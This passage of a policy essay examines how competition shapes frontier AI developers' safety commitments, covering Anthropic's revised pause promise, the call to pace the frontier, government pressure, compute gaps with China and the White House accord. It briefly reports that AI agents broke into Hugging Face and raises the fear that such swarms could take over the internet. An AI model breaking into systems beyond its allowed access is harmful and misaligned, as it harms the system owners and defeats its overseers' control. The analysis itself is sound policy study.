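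Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* includes a reply from only one company, Mistral, which was not one of the four. Mistral said the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own controls. Tegmark said the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies.

### Other reasons to rewrite a promise

Some early promises were hard to carry out. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of safety tests every three months. The company found that this made its teams test often instead of thoroughly, and in 2024 it changed the interval to six months. It also dropped a required sixfold buffer between the models it tested and dangerous ones, because its methods couldn't measure one with confidence. Anthropic didn't mention rivals in explaining either change, and both look like ordinary corrections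 to a first attempt.

A similar defence partly fits the 2026 rewrite. Two weeks before it, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A rule based on a threshold that nobody can measure needs changing. Yet the timing also fits the view that competition weakened the commitment, since a promise barely constrains a developer until a model comes near the level at which it applies. Difficulty measuring a threshold is also a reason to write a better one, and it doesn't explain why a promise to delay should depend on what competitors do.

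Companies might also relax a rule because they learn that a danger is smaller than they feared. Anthropic did this in 2024, when it decided that a model with a certain level of ability to copy itself and adapt did not need stronger safeguards for that reason alone. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without giving a comparable reason.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers didn't think developers' safeguards were good enough to make their old promises unnecessary. They considered Anthropic's filters against misuse and Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments constructive attempts to prevent a catastrophe, but judged such attempts "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the industry's reliance on studying a model's inner workings and reading its written reasoning, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

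Reviewers less worried about AI might have been kinder. But Anthropic accepts in its own policy that when a developer first argues that its models won't carry out sabotage, the argument may rely heavily on the limits of the models' abilities. That kind of safety disappears as models improve. The 2026 rewrite weakened the promise to pause, but it also introduced regular reports in which Anthropic assesses the risk from its models, and these gave outsiders more to criticise.

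### The call to pace the frontier

Seven months after the rewrite, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. One reason Amodei (2026) gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own.

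He proposed that companies take enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders checking that they had, rather than halt development. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He also thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

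Anthropic committed to taking only one of the plan's three steps by itself, which was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Common limits on speed would require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries, with government support, and then between governments, including authoritarian ones. As in the February policy, Anthropic acts alone where this would weaken its position only slightly, and asks for joint action where slowing down could lose it the lead.

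Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Musk backed the call on the day it became news. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon joined them. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had already written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as hoping for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established".

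Agreement of this kind commits a company to little. The Future of Life Institute had noted in July that the companies' earlier statements in favour of a pause all depended on several companies in several countries stopping together, and that none would stop first.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public. Other critics, cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

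It is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic's proposals serve its own interests. A speed limit that applied equally to everyone would preserve its lead, and the cost of audits would fall hardest on small newcomers. Support from companies behind Anthropic doesn't remove the suspicion, because they would also benefit if the leader slowed down or newcomers stayed out. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which would reduce this problem. A rule can also serve the company that proposed it and still make everyone safer, so its details matter more than the motives behind it.

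### What Anthropic then did alone

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company's safety work wasn't ready. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

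No security incident prompted Anthropic's six-week training delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Judging by how fast OpenAI's flagship had been improving, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in mid-November was also about six weeks. Anthropic's policy did not require it to give up that time in so close a race, so the company acted more cautiously than it had promised in writing.

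Anthropic's waiting period for new models shows the pull of competition more plainly. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable, though Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. He supposes that, once AI can fully improve itself, it might need six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days each time would add 12 weeks in total, while Amodei's recommended wait would add 12 to 18 months.

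Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can also start a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He gives no figures, and he is describing his own company's success. He also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that leading isn't worth this acceleration, because Anthropic's standards are still far too low and it could set the same example from second place.

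### Telling erosion from ordinary revision

Ordinary revision should make rules stricter about as often as it makes them looser. Anthropic's record is mixed. It added thresholds for AI research in 2024 and for state weapons programmes in March 2025. Two months later it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In April 2026 it gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request outside reviews. However, the promise to stop has only been loosened, and that is the promise most likely to make a developer lose its lead.

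The timing of changes can also help show whether competition caused them. If it did, rules should loosen soon after a rival releases a less protected system or when a developer's lead shrinks. Changes that follow new test results or failed procedures would instead suggest that developers were acting on what they had learned. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment under its clause, so outsiders could compare the date with its rivals' releases.

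Developers' conduct matters more than the wording of their safety frameworks, but it is harder to track. The most useful figures would be the number of weeks between the end of training and release, the share of staff and computing power devoted to safety, and the number of launches that safety teams stopped. Developers would have to report these in the same way for several years. If all of them fell while the race was close, that would be good evidence of a race to the bottom, even if every framework had become longer. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence against this, but it is a single case.

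Anthropic's appendix also makes the company's explanation testable. If all of Anthropic's close competitors could show strong safety measures, it would have to delay any highly capable model until its own measures were at least as good. If it then found a new reason not to delay, it could no longer convincingly blame competition from careless rivals.

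## How state backing changes the contest

State backing makes a race to the bottom and catch-up gambles more likely, because governments seem to mind losing more than companies do. Anthropic could delay its next model by six weeks when its closest rivals were other American companies, but a government may be less willing to accept such a delay in a race against another country. However, state backing weakens the selection effect between countries, because their resources differ so much that caution is unlikely to decide which one leads. Within a country, a government can use its contracts and rules to favour either careful or careless developers.

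### How bad it would be for a country to lose

In July 2025 President Trump said that the United States would do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, according to CIO Dive. A government that meant this literally would accept almost any risk of disaster. The political scientist James Fearon gives governments a reason to fear defeat less in his paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection on the contest between the United States and China that the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned.

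Fearon argues that AGI will not free any country from nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons in a single strike that nobody could test in advance. The defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks, or deliver its weapons in other ways. A nuclear power that lost the AI race could therefore still deter an invasion, even by a rival with a far stronger economy and army.

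If he is right, nuclear powers should have an enmity well below 1 and should refuse many risks that a government would accept if defeat meant conquest.

But Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that a state might attack because it fears that its rival will soon be able to disarm it, even if no AI could make that possible. Trailing companies can't attack the leader. An attack on a data centre would set the leader back however careful it had been, so the less cautious side would not necessarily gain. Mueller suggests that states could protect their AI facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals reassurance such as shared technology. Retaliation is a weak threat against sabotage because the victim may not know who did it.

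The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states can only guess at each other's abilities, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety, as he says companies already do. Kreps is mainly concerned with wars that start by miscalculation, while Brundage is also concerned with accidents and misuse. A fast, open race could make such wars less likely but accidents and misuse more likely, since developers would have less time for safety work.

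### What a government can do that a company can't

A company can lose no more than it owns, but a government would face the deaths, damage and lost tax revenue in its own country. In Qi's model, companies release harmful products early because the public bears the harm. A government that owned one of those companies would have reason to wait longer. It would have less reason to worry about harm abroad, although the loss of control over a superintelligence would endanger its own country too.

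Governments can also fund safety and speed together. A company that needs more chips for safety work usually has to take them from research or its customers. A government can supply extra chips for safety alone, so the developer becomes more careful without slowing down. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists other help that no company could match, including classified intelligence, expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing facilities.

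Finally, a government can bind all its developers at once. In the NovaMind and Chronos example, a law requiring both companies to delay would give each its second-best result instead of its third. The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary measures. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* nevertheless describes the June 2026 order as the most far-reaching federal move into the AI market. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded, had required some developers to notify the government before training and to share safety tests, but it did not encourage them to hand over the models themselves before selling them.

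### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also penalize a developer for caution. Anthropic asked for assurances that the American military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger the military.

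Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

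The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the majority of the appeals court agreed. The concern is understandable, since a supplier that can change a model's behaviour might make it fail or refuse during an operation. But a developer needs similar control to fix a dangerous fault after release, so the same reasoning could count against safety measures.

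The case is about what customers may do with a model, not how much work goes into making it safe. A company could accept every military use and still spend a year checking that its model had no hidden aims. The dispute therefore doesn't show that the Pentagon punishes work on misalignment, or that a less careful developer won. Anthropic still had the top capability score in November.

A government could create a selection effect even if caution did not slow development. Suppose two projects are equally capable on average, with capability anywhere between 0 and 1, and safety work slows neither of them. If the government gives the project with fewer restrictions chips and contracts that add 0.2 to its capability, the earlier formula implies that this project wins 68% of the time instead of 50%. Supporting the more careful project would have the opposite effect. The American government has also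 held developers back, as when it temporarily suspended Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds.

### Computing power and caution between countries

Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026) made this estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power Huawei's buildings could supply to computers, then used sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They put the total at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in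 early 2028.

Suppose an American project had all of Colossus 2, a Chinese project had all of Horinger, and both used equally good methods. The American project could devote 93% of its computing power to safety and still have as much left for research as its rival had in total. If it put all its computing power into research instead, it could work about 3.7 times as fast as its rival, assuming that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as one of the models below does. The unsafe developers in the laboratory races were only 1.5 times as fast as the safe ones.

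Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than a comparison of two data centres suggests. In October, Moonshot AI trailed the leader by 12 points, which is about six months of progress at the rate OpenAI's flagship was improving that autumn. An American developer that spent six extra months on safety could therefore lose much of its lead, despite having far more chips.

Governments influence the size of the gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and say that export controls limit its most important ways of catching up. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. An H200 calculates about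 as fast as an H100, so the sale would equal about 37 Horingers. A decision like that could affect who leads far more than a few weeks of safety testing would.

A larger lead lets the leader be more careful, if it chooses to be. A larger lead could also make the trailing country more willing to take risks, as in the three-level model of a race between states.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. The accord covers the companies' AI models in general, not just superintelligent ones. Each company promised four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board.

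*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes these promises as voluntary, and the accord sets no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In October the government's AI task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

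The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced the following deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
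| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The White House says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", The Jerusalem Post reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The break-ins of that summer were failures of this kind. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an outside evaluator helps rivals hold back by letting each see what the others have built. An auditor who reports only to the company would not have that effect.

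### What makes companies hurry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, examines whether the accord would slow the race. It considers three equal labs moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow the common rule that maximises their joint profits. The longer timeline gives researchers more time to learn how to make each system safe.

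Gan calculates how much an extra month must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept the delay. (One per cent of hazard is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe when the total is small.) Under the common rule, the labs would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25%. A racing lab would require 8.3%, which has three parts:

| Part | Size | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | 0.25% | Profits are worth slightly less if they arrive a month later |
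| Harm to other labs | 0.50% | Each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so impatience weighs three times as much |
| The contest | 7.5% | Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize |

With *N* labs, the total is

*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*v*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *k* is the decisiveness of the contest, and *v* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan sets *r* at 0.25%, *k* at 0.075 and *v* at one-half. At that decisiveness, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

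Gan assumes that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, then chooses the level of decisiveness that makes them do so. The 7.5% attributed to the contest is therefore the remainder that the other two parts can't explain, rather than a measurement.

Gan also estimates how much of the danger comes from the contest. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. The common rule would reduce it to 6%, so removing the contest achieves 91% of the possible reduction. But if labs first had to count all the hazard they added, that alone would cut the risk to 33%, and removing the contest would account for only 39% of the reduction. These two shares average 65%. If racing carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the average would be 44%, so the contest is the larger cause only when the danger is high.

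### Why audits might not slow the race

Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the labs, because each would gain as much as before from speeding up. Audits could still make labs do more safety work. If every lab raised safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would offset part of the improvement by raising research's share from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would reduce the risk to 4%.

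The conclusion follows largely from the assumptions. The accord sets no limit on speed, and the model has no auditor who could find a fault and persuade a company to delay a release. Labs in the model also earn nothing from customers along the way, which is why they can put 75% of their computing power into research, 25% into safety and none into serving customers. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less. Gan's more useful point is that turning the accord's four layers into law would make them compulsory but still let each company choose its own speed.

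Gan finds two policies that do slow the race. One is a common limit on the share of computing power that labs use for research. The other is for every lab to publish its discoveries immediately, so that none can get ahead. Bostrom's argument implied that openness would strengthen the selection effect, but Gan assumes that publication makes all the labs arrive together. In practice, publication would probably be slower and less complete, and foreign rivals could read it too.

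### A rule at home and a rival abroad

Gan's common rule covers labs in one country and adds 51 months to their race, more than eight times the roughly six-month US lead over China's best open-weight model. If the United States adopted such a rule alone, a Chinese project could probably overtake. If the delay were capped at 12 months, the best common rule would still leave a 47% risk, and the cap would still be longer than the US lead. The US government's power to restrain its own companies therefore depends on how far ahead they are, or on whether China slows down too.

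An agreement would be hard to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, point out that military and civilian AI often work in the same way, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Governments could pay more for products that met the standard and exclude companies that did not comply. The cartel would enforce restrictions with the same kind of buying power that the Pentagon used against a developer's restrictions. But separating military from civilian systems wouldn't slow the development of either, and inspectors would still have to look inside the labs to see how careful they were.
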